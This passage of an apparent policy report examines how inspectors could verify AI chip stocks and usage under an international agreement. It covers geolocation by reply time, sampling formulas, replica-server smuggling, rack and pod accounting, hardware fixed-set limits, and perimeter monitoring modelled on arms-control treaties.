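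The fibre speed isn't quite the physical limit, because radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 km per second. At that speed, the 0.8-millisecond reply allows a distance of 120 km, so Kaliningrad is possible again. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed, but then many chips that are where their owners say they are would fail the check, because ordinary internet traffic is too slow. Based on some experiments with real reply times, IAPS estimates that this could happen in more than half of cases.

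Internet traffic also takes detours. IAPS cites a data packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. A verifier can get a tighter estimate of a chip's distance by allowing for typical detours, but an operator with a private fibre link could then avoid those detours and make a distant chip seem closer than it is. An adversary who takes over a landmark can also falsify the times.

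According to IAPS, estimating a chip's location from its reply time is precise to between about 10 km and 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other factors, and the best recent algorithms have median errors below 10 km when landmarks are plentiful. That is often enough to identify a country. It can't distinguish two buildings on a campus, because a signal crosses a kilometre of fibre in 5 microseconds and small delays in network equipment can easily hide the difference. An operator could move 5,000 chips from the reference campus to a warehouse in the next town without noticeably changing the distance estimate. A sudden change in a chip's reply time might reveal the move, but a change in network routing can cause the same change.

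IAPS considers the method vulnerable to moderately and highly advanced adversaries, so the "high" rating seems too favorable for a treaty between major powers. The method is more convincing as a cheap way to catch commercial smugglers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

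### How many chips must inspectors check?

Inspectors who visit a site don't need to check every chip. If the books list N chips and d of them are missing, each missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of a random sample of n. The chance that all d stay out is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b, the chance of missing the loss that the inspectors are willing to accept, gives the approximation that nuclear inspectors use:

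n = N(1 − b^(1/d)).

For 1,000 chips missing from the reference campus and a 5% chance of missing the loss,

n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 300.

A thousand H100s could deliver about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so 300 checks are well worth making to detect a loss of that size. Smaller losses require much larger samples, about 2,950 chips if 100 are missing and nearly 26,000 if ten are. The sample size depends mainly on the share of chips missing. If 1% of a country's chips were missing, a sample of about 300 would be enough whether the country had 100,000 or 10 million, although 1% of 10 million is a far more dangerous loss.

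Inspectors might prefer to draw whole racks, since they have to walk to the rack anyway. The campus has 1,389 racks of 72 chips. If the operator took the 1,000 chips by emptying 14 racks, the inspectors would need

n = 1,389 × (1 − 0.05^(1/14)) ≈ 270 racks,

which contain more than 19,000 chips. If the operator instead took one chip from each of 1,000 racks, about 72% of racks would be short. The approximation is poor when so many units are affected, but the direct calculation is easy. Three randomly chosen racks would all be complete only about 2% of the time, so counting three racks in full is enough.

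An operator who knows that inspectors count whole racks will empty a few racks completely. Sampling individual chips at random avoids this problem because 300 chips are enough however the operator distributes the missing ones. It doesn't save much walking, since the 300 chips would be in about 270 different racks, but inspectors would read only one serial number instead of 72 in most of those racks.

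The sample also has to be unannounced. Given a week's notice, an operator could borrow chips from another site to fill the gaps. Recording each chip's serial number makes this harder, because the borrowed chips won't match the record, but it doesn't help if the operator can print new labels.

### Replicas with genuine-looking labels

In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a scheme that used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. One of the accused allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Epoch AI puts the value of the chips at $2.5 billion. The alleged method could work against any inspection that relies on labels.

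It also undermines the sampling formula, which assumes that inspectors will recognise a missing chip when they check for it. If they recognise a replica with probability p, they need about 1/p times as many checks. With p at 10%, the 300 checks become about 3,000. If a label check never exposes the replicas, inspectors will find nothing wrong even if they check all 100,000 labels.

The paper recommends that inspectors check that equipment works, examine labels for tampering and, on arrival, compare the credentials of the company's representatives with those it submitted beforehand. It suggests screening by serial number first, then confirming through attestation by a powered-on chip. The inspectors would also need to know that the attestation came from the server in front of them, since a replica with a network connection could forward the request to a real chip elsewhere. They could disconnect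 the server from outside networks before making the request.

Attestation could replace sampling for working chips, because software can query all 100,000 quickly. Inspectors would then use their samples to confirm that the responses came from inside the building and to check the chips that couldn't respond.

### Failures, spares and scrap

The chips that can't reply are broken, spare or in transit. A register needs a separate status for each, and a limit on how long a chip can keep that status, so that stolen chips can't be listed as "in transit" indefinitely.

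A study at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications found that about 0.45% of the center's 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s needed physical replacement each year. The rate is uncertain because it rests on only about five chips a year, and a fleet with a different workload or cooling system could have a different rate. At 0.45%, the reference campus would replace about 450 chips a year, or some 110 a quarter. If the campus sent away 1,500 chips in a quarter, as in the earlier stock account, ordinary failures would explain only a small part of that number. The operator might be retiring a batch of old servers, and the verifier would want to see them.

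*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that return requests would add only a small fraction to the replacements that data centers already make. That is plausible if a regulator spreads 300 requests over a whole country, but returning 300 chips for a single check would add two-thirds to the reference campus's normal yearly replacements.

Falsely reporting chips as scrapped is a simple way to remove them from the accounts. If an operator reported 450 failures a year and all of those chips still worked, each year's batch could deliver about 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP in its first year elsewhere, and the hidden stock would grow every year. Nuclear safeguards address a similar problem by covering material until the IAEA determines that it has been consumed or diluted beyond use, or has become practically irrecoverable. The equivalent for chips would be to keep each one in the accounts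 until an inspector sees it destroyed or the maker confirms its return.

Spare chips have to be counted too. A campus with 100,000 chips that keeps 1% in reserve has 1,000 in boxes, the same number that went missing in the sampling example. Delay-based location can't find them because they are powered off. Inspectors could seal the boxes and power up a few chips at each visit.

### The Chip Security Act

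The US Congress is close to requiring some of these checks for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that can show whether an exported AI chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

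The act leaves the choice of method open, so periodic audits at the approved destination and delay-based location would both count. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so a company could prepare for each visit. Her objection holds for the sampling argument, though the department could still require surprise inspections.

The industry has given mixed signals about whether the requirements are feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called them untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could comply but had never put it in writing, according to Infobae. Nvidia did not confirm his account. It has since announced that it will require some cloud customers outside the United States to use its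 Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits.

The act was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to keep it in the final version with minimal changes. Congress still had to publish and pass that version.

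Even if it passes, the act would not create the accounts that an international agreement needs. It covers exported chips but not those in American data centers, and it would be used to determine whether a chip has reached a forbidden country, not which building it is in.

### Possession without use

A chip can stay in its registered rack, answer every landmark on time and spend the whole month on a forbidden training run. Someone in another country can also use it remotely. The American rule of November 2026 addresses remote use by requiring export licences for chips going to data centers that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China. The chips' location alone would not reveal who was using them, so the verifier needs accounts of chip-hours.

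Keeping those accounts separately for every chip would not help much, because no single chip's entries would reveal a large training run. The register helps find holdings above a small limit, such as the 16 H100-equivalents in one draft treaty, if its locations are accurate enough. But 72 serial numbers at the same address could belong to chips in separate servers or to a single machine with very fast internal links, so the register would also need to record how the chips are connected.

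## Do racks and pods form natural units?

A rack makes a natural accounting unit if its chips share fast links that stop at the rack's edge, as they do in Nvidia's newest systems. Such racks are easy to count, and the wiring shows which chips belong together. Google's pods are harder to use as a unit because software can regroup the chips inside them. A frontier training run may not fit within either unit, since it can occupy hundreds of racks. Some researchers want hardware to block fast connections to chips outside an approved group, which would make the boundary enforceable. Nobody has built such a limit yet.

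### Fast links inside, slower links outside

The chips in an AI data center usually communicate over two networks. A scale-up network joins a group of chips, called a scale-up domain, so tightly that software can treat them as one large processor. A scale-out network, which uses Ethernet or a similar technology called InfiniBand, connects these domains to each other.

Builders use two networks because training produces two kinds of traffic. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so a group of chips shares it and constantly swaps intermediate results. Each group holds its own copy of the model and works on different data, and the groups mainly need to combine their results after each training step. This traffic between groups is lighter and follows a fixed pattern, so it makes sense to pay for the fastest links only inside the groups.

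Nvidia's rack-scale system for 2026, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 AI chips (GPUs). Nvidia lists 3 TB/s of bandwidth from each GPU to the others in the rack and 0.45 TB/s to everything outside, a drop by a factor of nearly seven. An earlier technical article from Nvidia gives 3.6 TB/s inside the rack, which would make the factor eight.

Other makers extend their fast links much further.

| System | Chips joined by fast links | Racks |
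|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1 |
| Amazon Trn3 UltraServer | Up to 144 | 2 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 160 |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 144 |

Power use varies just as widely. Nvidia says a 100 MW site can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which works out at 2.5 kW per GPU or 180 kW per rack. An Ironwood pod draws about 10 MW, as much as a whole data hall. A treaty that made the scale-up domain its accounting unit would therefore count a 180 kW rack and a 10 MW pod as one unit each.

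Product names don't help much in defining a unit either. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a "POD" of 40 racks, and Nvidia also sells a "SuperPOD" of eight NVL72 racks. In both, the fast links don't extend beyond each rack. Nvidia earlier called the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack the NVL144, because it counted the two computing dies in each GPU package separately. An agreement would have to define the unit by its links and specify whether a package with two dies counts as one chip or two. Otherwise, renaming a product could double the declared number of chips.

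### The case for counting racks

Nvidia describes the rack as "the primary unit of integration" in its recent designs. The GPUs, CPUs, switches and liquid cooling form one system, and any GPU can reach any other in the rack at the same speed. A buyer can't easily add a 73rd GPU to the fast network of a 72-GPU rack, because the rack has a fixed number of slots connected by thousands of short copper cables.

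Racks make the stock account simple to organise. If the reference campus consisted of 72-chip racks, the operator would declare 1,389 racks, each with a location, a power feed and a list of the chips inside. Inspectors could count all the racks in far less time than it would take to read 100,000 serial numbers. A rack is also hard to move discreetly, because it is large, has power and cooling connections, and leaves an obvious gap in the row when removed.

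The rack is also a convenient place to look for evidence of use. Its switches report detailed data on each link, which could show how many GPUs are connected and whether they are exchanging data. The operator controls those reports, so a verifier would need an independent way to trust them. Nvidia's Rubin systems might eventually provide one through what Nvidia calls the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which hardware encrypts a job's data and can prove which software is running. If it works as described, a rack could sign one statement listing its GPUs instead of 72 separate statements, one for each GPU.

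### Trays can leave without the rack

Counting racks gives an accurate chip count only if every rack is full. A full Vera Rubin rack has 18 trays with four GPUs each, but Nvidia designed the system to keep working when some trays are missing, so a working rack may hold fewer than 72 GPUs. Technicians can also swap the trays that hold the switches without shutting the rack down, while traffic takes another route. These features help data centers avoid interruptions, but they make the rack a less reliable accounting unit.

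An operator could take one tray from each of the reference campus's 1,389 racks and leave every rack in place and running. The 5,556 missing chips could deliver about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilization, more than two-thirds of a 10^26 FLOP run. The rack account therefore has to record each tray and the serial numbers of its chips. Inspectors would also have to open some racks, but checking three complete racks would usually expose a loss spread this evenly, as the sampling example showed.

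Racks also differ greatly in capacity. Nvidia lists the Vera Rubin rack's peak as 288 × 10^15 FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format often used for training, which makes it equal to about 288 H100s. In the 4-bit format that Nvidia also offers for training, the peak is nearly nine times as high. A verifier could learn little about capacity from a declaration of "500 racks" without knowing the model of each rack, and would still have to agree with the operator on which format to use for the conversion.

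### Google's pods can change shape

An Ironwood pod has fixed copper connections within each rack and adjustable optical ones between racks. Each rack is a basic block of 64 TPUs, arranged as a cube with four chips along each edge. Links from the faces of the cube run through optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another. Google can connect a block to different neighbours by turning the mirrors, without moving any cables.

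This lets Google divide one pod into several slices for different jobs. A customer might rent a slice of 256 chips (four blocks) while another job uses 4,096. When a rack fails, the switches can replace it with a working one from elsewhere in the pod. The same racks might belong to different slices the next day.

The slice is a poor accounting unit because a chip could move from a slice reserved for inference to one used for training within seconds, leaving a trace only in Google's software records. Under the rule that nuclear inspectors apply to transfers, each regrouping would be an inventory change, and a busy pod might generate hundreds of entries a day unrelated to diversion.

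The whole pod is a better choice because the fibres to the shared switches limit which racks can join. A verifier could treat the pod as the unit and ignore movement inside it. But this only works if the optical network has a boundary. One proposed network of racks and optical switches could link more than 100,000 chips at very high bandwidth. If a campus used that design, the scale-up domain might span the whole campus.

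### A training run uses many domains

Even with newer chips, a frontier run is too large for a single rack. A 10^26 FLOP run lasting 30 days at 40% utilization would need about 335 Vera Rubin racks in the 16-bit format. Even if the developer could do all the work in the 4-bit format at the same utilization, which is optimistic, the run would need 39 racks.

Google's pods come closer to containing a whole training run. A pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips could complete 10^26 FLOP in a little over ten months even if the chips were no faster than H100s, and they are faster. But the largest runs have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and developers don't like to wait ten months. They can join several pods over the scale-out network.

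The drop in bandwidth at the edge of a domain doesn't prevent this. Vera Rubin GPUs lose most of their bandwidth at the rack's edge but keep 0.45 TB/s each, plenty for combining results between groups. Nvidia builds its scale-out network for this purpose, and says the Rubin platform treats the data center as "the unit of compute". The rack is the natural unit for the people who install and repair the machines, but a developer planning a training run thinks in terms of the cluster.

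### The fixed-set proposal

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a "fixed set" that would make the edge of the domain matter much more. Chips could communicate at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips, and very slowly with anything outside it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes how a manufacturer could assemble chips into a pod and authorise each one to connect only to the others. A hardware root of trust, a protected component that stores keys and checks that firmware is genuine, would guard the list of chips in the pod. The chips would check for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they found any.

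The limit relies on permitted work moving far less data in and out of a rack than forbidden work does. To run a model with a trillion two-byte weights, a rack has to load 2 TB once and can then answer questions for days. If the rack joins others in a conventional training run for that model, it has to exchange a similar amount of data after every step, and a step may last only seconds.

On the ordinary scale-out network, a Vera Rubin rack can send 2 TB in about an eighth of a second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to restrict communication outside an authorised pod to less than 1 GB/s, which came out of a request for comment by BIS, the US export-control agency. The same transfer would take at least 28 seconds if that limit applied to each chip, and more than half an hour if it applied to the pod as a whole. A 28-second delay would hardly affect loading a model,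 but a training run that paused that long after every step would leave its chips idle most of the time.

A fixed set would help with both accounts. For the chip account, the pod's membership would no longer depend on what the operator reports, because the chips would enforce it. For the chip-hour account, each pod would have a known maximum output, which the operator couldn't easily combine with that of other pods. Diverted chips would also be less useful. The 5,000 in the earlier example would form about 70 separate machines if they were in fixed sets of 72, and none of these could reach even 10^24 FLOP in a year.

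The protection this gives depends on the size of the set. The table shows what different groups could produce in a year on their own at 40% utilization.

| Fixed set | Capacity in H100-equivalents | FLOP in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 72 H100s | 72 | 9.1 × 10^23 |
| One Vera Rubin rack, 16-bit format | 288 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| One Vera Rubin rack, 4-bit format | 2,520 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 9,216 chips as fast as H100s | 9,216 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

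A set the size of a rack would stay well below a 10^26 FLOP limit, but one the size of Google's pods would not, so Google would have to accept smaller pods or a different kind of check. Any chip count written into an agreement would also need regular revision, because a rack with the same number of chips becomes more powerful with each generation.

### An adjustable alternative

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip may communicate with. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and would check another chip's identity before exchanging data with it. A trusted body such as a regulator could raise or lower the cap. An operator with permission for a large run could then form a large cluster and return to small groups afterwards.

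Limiting how many other chips each chip can link to directly doesn't by itself limit the size of the cluster. A TPU in an Ironwood pod has direct links to only six neighbours, yet data can pass from neighbour to neighbour across all 9,216 chips. The rule therefore has to cap the size of the whole connected group, which is harder to enforce because a chip or switch can usually detect only the devices next to it.

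Cluster management software monitors the whole network, so it would be the easiest place to enforce the cap if the operator cooperated, but a dishonest operator could alter the software. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip and controlling who receives the keys. A chip outside the approved group might still be physically connected to the others, but it couldn't read what they sent.

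### What exists so far

Nobody has yet built the enforced limit. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Nvidia's hardware already provides fast links within a group, but the restriction on outside traffic "does not yet exist". The paper rates limits built into chips as speculative, its lowest category, and external limits on cluster size as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

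When O'Gara and colleagues wrote, the H100 could encrypt traffic between a single GPU and the rest of its server. They expected that protecting jobs on several GPUs would also require encrypting the fast links between them. The protected mode in the Rubin racks suggests that Nvidia has made progress on this for commercial reasons, but that mode keeps a customer's data safe and doesn't limit how many racks can work together.

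The sealed enclosures proposed by Petrie and colleagues are another possible basis for a unit. Each enclosure could hold several AI chips under a single supervising processor, and processors in different enclosures could authenticate one another. The supervising processor could block its chips unless it received regular firmware updates, for example every three months. These updates would let the parties change a limit on cluster size after the hardware had shipped.

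An external limit could come sooner. The operator could fit slower network equipment between racks, and inspectors could check the cables leaving each rack. They would need seals or cameras to make sure nobody added cables later. Baker and colleagues suggest a less restrictive approach, which would let the operator build clusters of any size. Devices called network taps would copy the data passing between chips so that a verifier could compare it with the declared work. Taps could fit some existing hardware, though the strongest versions would require new equipment around the chips.

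### Cost and flexibility

Repairs are a problem for a fixed set of chips because each replacement changes the set. At the failure rate of 0.45% a year used earlier, about 28% of 72-chip racks would need at least one new chip each year, or nearly 390 racks on the reference campus. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement of broken hardware as an open question. A week-long approval process would needlessly lose operators computing time, but one that was too easy would give them a way to add chips.

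The limit would also affect legitimate work. Nvidia's Rubin platform lets racks share the stored context of long conversations, so that a model doesn't have to process the same text again. A limit of 1 GB/s per chip would make this much slower. Scientific simulations that run across many racks could slow down even more. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues left the question of the right bandwidth limit to further research. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no quantitative study of a limit that would stop frontier training while allowing other large computations.

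*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that static limits, such as export controls on chip performance, are of little use when someone wants to run frontier models. It favours chips that normally run at full speed and slow down only when necessary. The same objection applies to a permanently fixed set of chips. An adjustable cap would address it, but would require a remote control that an attacker could target.

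Limits built into chips would also take years to introduce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop governance features in chips, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Until then, most of the world's chips would have no built-in limit, and an operator who wanted a large cluster could keep using the old ones.

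A limit based on fixed sets of devices needs tighter security than a chip register does. To hide 1,000 chips from a register, an operator has to falsify 1,000 entries. O'Gara and colleagues warn that compromising a small number of devices could be enough to carry combined results between fixed sets, which would make the limit much easier to get around.

Better training methods could make even that unnecessary. Developers are learning to exchange results less often, so that groups of chips can train together over slow links. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore expects fixed sets to bring modest near-term benefits and considers their long-term value increasingly questionable. It recommends using them only alongside methods that track or limit total compute use. An operator who could coordinate 1,389 racks over slow links could again use most of the reference campus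 for a single run, even if every rack stayed within its own limit.

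## Can a data hall or building serve as the boundary?

Software can join hundreds of racks into one machine, so a verifier might prefer a physical boundary that software can't change, such as a building's walls. A building is a good unit for counting chips, because hardware has to leave through a few doors that inspectors can watch. It is a weaker unit for measuring chip-hours, because the largest clusters now extend over several buildings. A data hall has the same weakness and is harder to guard.

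### What is inside, and what crosses the walls

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs in five buildings. Each building has about 30 MW of power and four data halls, so the average is 16,600 GPUs per building and about 4,150 per hall. If the reference campus had the same layout, each building would hold 20,000 chips and each hall 5,000.

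Data halls take up much of a data-center building. The rest includes power rooms with switchboards and batteries, network rooms where outside fibre connects to the building's cables, and a loading dock with space to store and unpack equipment.

| What crosses | At the building's wall | At a hall's wall |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Loading dock and a few other doors | Internal doors that technicians use for repairs |
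| People | Staffed entrance | Several doors, usually with card readers |
| Electricity | Supply from the grid or on-site generators | Cables from the power rooms |
| Heat | Cooling equipment outside or on the roof | Air or water, often shared with other halls |
| Data | Fibre through the network rooms | Cables to other halls and the network rooms |

Electricity is the one thing that may be easier to track by hall. In Meta's design each hall has three main switchboards, so three meters would cover it. Meta planned for each switchboard to supply 2.7 MW to computing equipment and 0.3 MW to cooling, but cooling sometimes needed more in summer. Ardestani and colleagues also found that readings from the racks' power supplies are consistently too high, so Meta corrects them with sensors on the panels that feed several racks. A verifier who relied on the uncorrected readings would overestimate how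 much work the chips could have done.

### Guarding the exits of a missile plant

Arms inspectors can watch a site's boundary without going inside, a method called perimeter and portal monitoring. A fence with sensors and patrols forces all traffic through a few gates, or portals, where inspectors check anything big enough to matter.

The United States and the Soviet Union monitored missile plants at their boundaries under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could not enter the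 plant, but at Votkinsk they weighed and measured railcars, scanned the missiles inside, and could have a missile canister opened eight times a year.

Even under that arrangement, the two sides had to negotiate over equipment. In March 1990 they disagreed about whether the American X-ray scanner for railcars was ready. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, in The Moscow Times, describes a missile leaving the plant during the dispute. According to the Federation of American Scientists, officials agreed on changes to address Soviet concerns, and the scanner was working by the end of the month. The monitoring lasted until 31 May 2001, when the treaty's inspection rights ended.

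The 1991 START treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, included similar monitoring. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the permitted equipment, from fence sensors and infrared beams to cameras and devices for authenticating their data. It also lets any vehicle too small to contain a controlled item leave without further inspection.

### Applying it to chips

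In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose the same method for data centers. Chips and other materials would pass through jointly monitored portals. They think data centers' existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could monitor them. Inspectors would also use cameras inside, preferably their own, to see whether anyone adds, removes or modifies chips. They estimate that portal monitoring could be ready in under two years with strong political support, but they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

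Guarding the exits matters because stolen chips would be hard to find. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would need only about 6 MW. One hall on the reference campus holds that many chips.

Chips are much harder to screen for than missiles. At the American plant at Magna, Utah, 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet inspectors could ignore most of the cargo because they had the right to inspect only items more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. A server tray with four GPUs fits in the back of a car, and a single GPU fits in a rucksack. Inspectors at a data center would therefore have to check cars and bags as well as lorries. They would have to check them on the way in as well as on the way out, because an operator might bring in undeclared chips.

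On the other hand, few chips need to leave the building. At the failure rate of 0.45% a year used earlier, a building with 20,000 chips would send out about 90 broken ones a year, or fewer than two a week. Inspectors could examine each one by hand and check its serial number. Large deliveries and removals would be rarer, and the operator could announce them in advance. It would be harder to find a few chips hidden among the disks, cables and other parts that routinely leave.

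A more basic difference is that a missile has to leave the factory before anyone can use it, while a chip can be used without leaving the building. Portal monitoring can therefore support the stock account but not the chip-hour account. Scher and Thiergart note that joint monitoring of network traffic could reduce the risk of someone improperly moving a model's weights.

### Moving hardware between halls

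Suppose the operator of the reference campus wants to move 5,000 chips, or about 70 full racks. Taking them to another site requires several lorries, a crew at the loading dock and somewhere to unload. If the destination is also monitored, its inspectors will record the arrival, and their record should match the record of the departure.

Technicians can move the same racks to the hall next door just by taking them down a corridor. The only written record may be a change in the operator's inventory software. Cameras could record the move, but inspectors would have to distinguish it from ordinary work, since staff already carry spare parts and broken equipment through the hall doors every day. Making each hall a separate unit would also mean guarding 20 boundaries on the reference campus instead of five.

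If the whole building is one unit, moving chips between halls doesn't affect its stock account, because the chips are still inside. Such moves matter only if the halls are subject to different rules. For example, an operator who had promised to keep one hall switched off could quietly swap that hall's working chips for broken ones from another. To guard against this, inspectors would need seals on the first hall's doors or serial-number checks inside it.

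### Clusters that outgrew their buildings

A few years ago, a single cluster often filled a building. Meta (2025) describes two clusters from late 2023, each with 24,000 H100s and designed to use all the power available in one building. When its researchers wanted more computing power, Meta emptied five neighbouring data centers and joined them into a single cluster of 129,000 H100s within months. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), also about Meta's systems, says that a training cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs "inevitably spans" several buildings.

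Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, combines ordinary data-center buildings, leased space and weatherproof tents. Meta's *Building the Backbone of AI* (2026) describes them as one training machine and gives the radius as five kilometres in one passage and ten in another. Each tent holds 19,008 GPUs and uses 34 MW. The fibre between the sites runs in trenches up to six metres deep, with more than 200,000 fibres on each path.

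Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimated in October 2026 that the cluster had 536,000 H100-equivalents. It counted ten operating structures, four of them tents, and projected a total of 27 by mid-2028. QTS, a company that rents out data-center space, owns one of the operating buildings, and Vantage, another such company, was building three more.

Microsoft has tried to keep more of the cluster in one building. Its Fairwater site in Wisconsin has three buildings on 315 acres, and Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* says a single network will connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs there. According to Lockwood, who has published technical notes on the design, the GPUs are in one large two-storey building and work as a single cluster. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* explains that two storeys keep the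 cables short, which matters because even tens of metres of extra fibre add a measurable delay.

At a site like this, the building contains the local cluster, but a single job can extend beyond the building because Microsoft also connects Fairwater sites in different states.

### A wall through the middle of a machine

Distance still affects how work is arranged in a cluster that spans buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that messages between racks in the same network zone take 7 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack. Messages between zones take 15 times as long, and messages between buildings take 30 times as long. Meta therefore keeps each complete copy of a model within one building or zone, so that mainly the lighter traffic between copies has to travel between buildings or zones.

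Even this traffic could hide the transfer of a finished model to an undeclared site. If a building sends 2 TB (the size of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example) after every ten-second training step, it sends the equivalent of 8,640 copies of the model a day. One more copy would not visibly change the total.

The links between buildings could carry far more traffic than the fixed-set proposal would allow. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) says that the local networks can typically carry about 4.5 times as much traffic as their connections to the layer that joins the buildings. Each GPU at the 83,000-GPU site has 100 GB/s of bandwidth for training traffic. At the same ratio, each could send about 22 GB/s out of the building, compared with the proposal's limit of 1 GB/s.

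A verifier at the wall would therefore record a nearly constant transfer. The nuclear rules treat a transfer between areas as an event worth reporting, but here it would show only that the machine was running. The amount of traffic alone would not distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one. Recording fingerprints of the traffic, as in one proposal described earlier, could provide evidence about the declared work.

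Separate chip-hour accounts for each building would also be misleading, because they can show discrepancies when nobody has hidden anything. Suppose a training run uses 60 million chip-hours across the five buildings of the reference campus in a month. The operator assigns 12 million to each building, but four buildings contributed 13 million each and the fifth, after a network fault, only 8 million. If meters correctly measure the idle time, the first four will each have 1 million unexplained chip-hours, and the fifth will appear to have used 4 million more than it had available. These errors cancel when the verifier adds the five accounts together.

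The operator could avoid this by recording where each part of the run took place. A verifier could repeat a segment of training in a trusted computing center to confirm the result, but that wouldn't show which building produced it. To divide the work correctly between buildings, the verifier would need trustworthy measurements from each one. An account for the whole cluster wouldn't require that division.

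### Halls change more easily than buildings

The contents of a data hall or building can change quickly. When Meta emptied the five data centers, it designed robots to move racks and dug new fibre trenches, according to Converge Digest. The stock accounts would have changed almost completely within months, although the buildings would have remained the same units.

A hall's boundary is less dependable than a building's. An operator can divide a hall with a wire-mesh cage, combine it with the room next door or convert it from ordinary servers to AI racks. A company that rents out data-center space may lease halls separately, so a hall and the duty to declare its chips can pass to a new tenant. A building can be sold or leased too, but changing its outer walls or loading docks takes construction work that inspectors can see.

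Leases also complicate building accounts. In a building like the one QTS owns at Prometheus, the landlord may control the gates while the tenant, Meta, controls the chips. An agreement would have to bind both, because inspectors need the landlord's permission to install portal equipment and the tenant's records to check the racks. A building with several tenants could have one stock account with a separate list for each chip owner.

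New construction also requires an agreed definition of a building. A tent with 19,008 GPUs should count as one, although its walls do little to stop someone from removing equipment. A fence around a row of tents would be easier to guard than the individual tents.

### Where a building works well

The method works best at storage sites. A warehouse of boxed chips has no computing to account for and needs few deliveries, so inspectors can seal most of the doors, watch the remaining one and sample serial numbers inside. Such a warehouse is the closest match to the item areas where nuclear inspectors count sealed fuel assemblies.

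A building also works well as the boundary for chips that an agreement requires to stay switched off. In a busy building with 20,000 chips, 100 chips doing secret work would add only 140 kW to a load of 28 MW, which changes in cooling could easily hide. If the whole building were supposed to be off, the same 140 kW would stand out against the small load from lights and security equipment.

Heat provides a second check that doesn't depend on the operator's meters. In August 2026, Epoch AI used infrared drone video to judge which of six tents at Prometheus were operating. Only four had bright roof vents. Similar images of a large building could show that a supposedly idle cluster had started up, though a few dozen active chips might produce too little heat to notice.

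An isolated cluster is a third good case if all its chips are in one building and inspectors can confirm that no high-speed fibre leads out. The building then contains the whole machine, and inspectors can monitor its few remaining network connections. The verifier would still have to account for the cluster's chip-hours, because 20,000 H100s at 40% utilization could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run on their own in about five months.

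## Does a campus with its own grid connection make a better boundary?

A campus is usually a better boundary than a single building, because it encloses more of the cluster and outsiders can check some of what the operator declares. A site that uses more than 100 MW needs a substation, a lot of cooling equipment and an agreement with a utility, all of which are hard to hide. The power supply also limits how many chips the site can run, but a verifier who knows only how much power a campus uses could be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of two.

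If the boundary is the whole campus, the operator no longer has to divide a training run's chip-hours between buildings or report racks that move between them. But the totals are larger, so an error of a given percentage covers more chips.

### What outsiders can see

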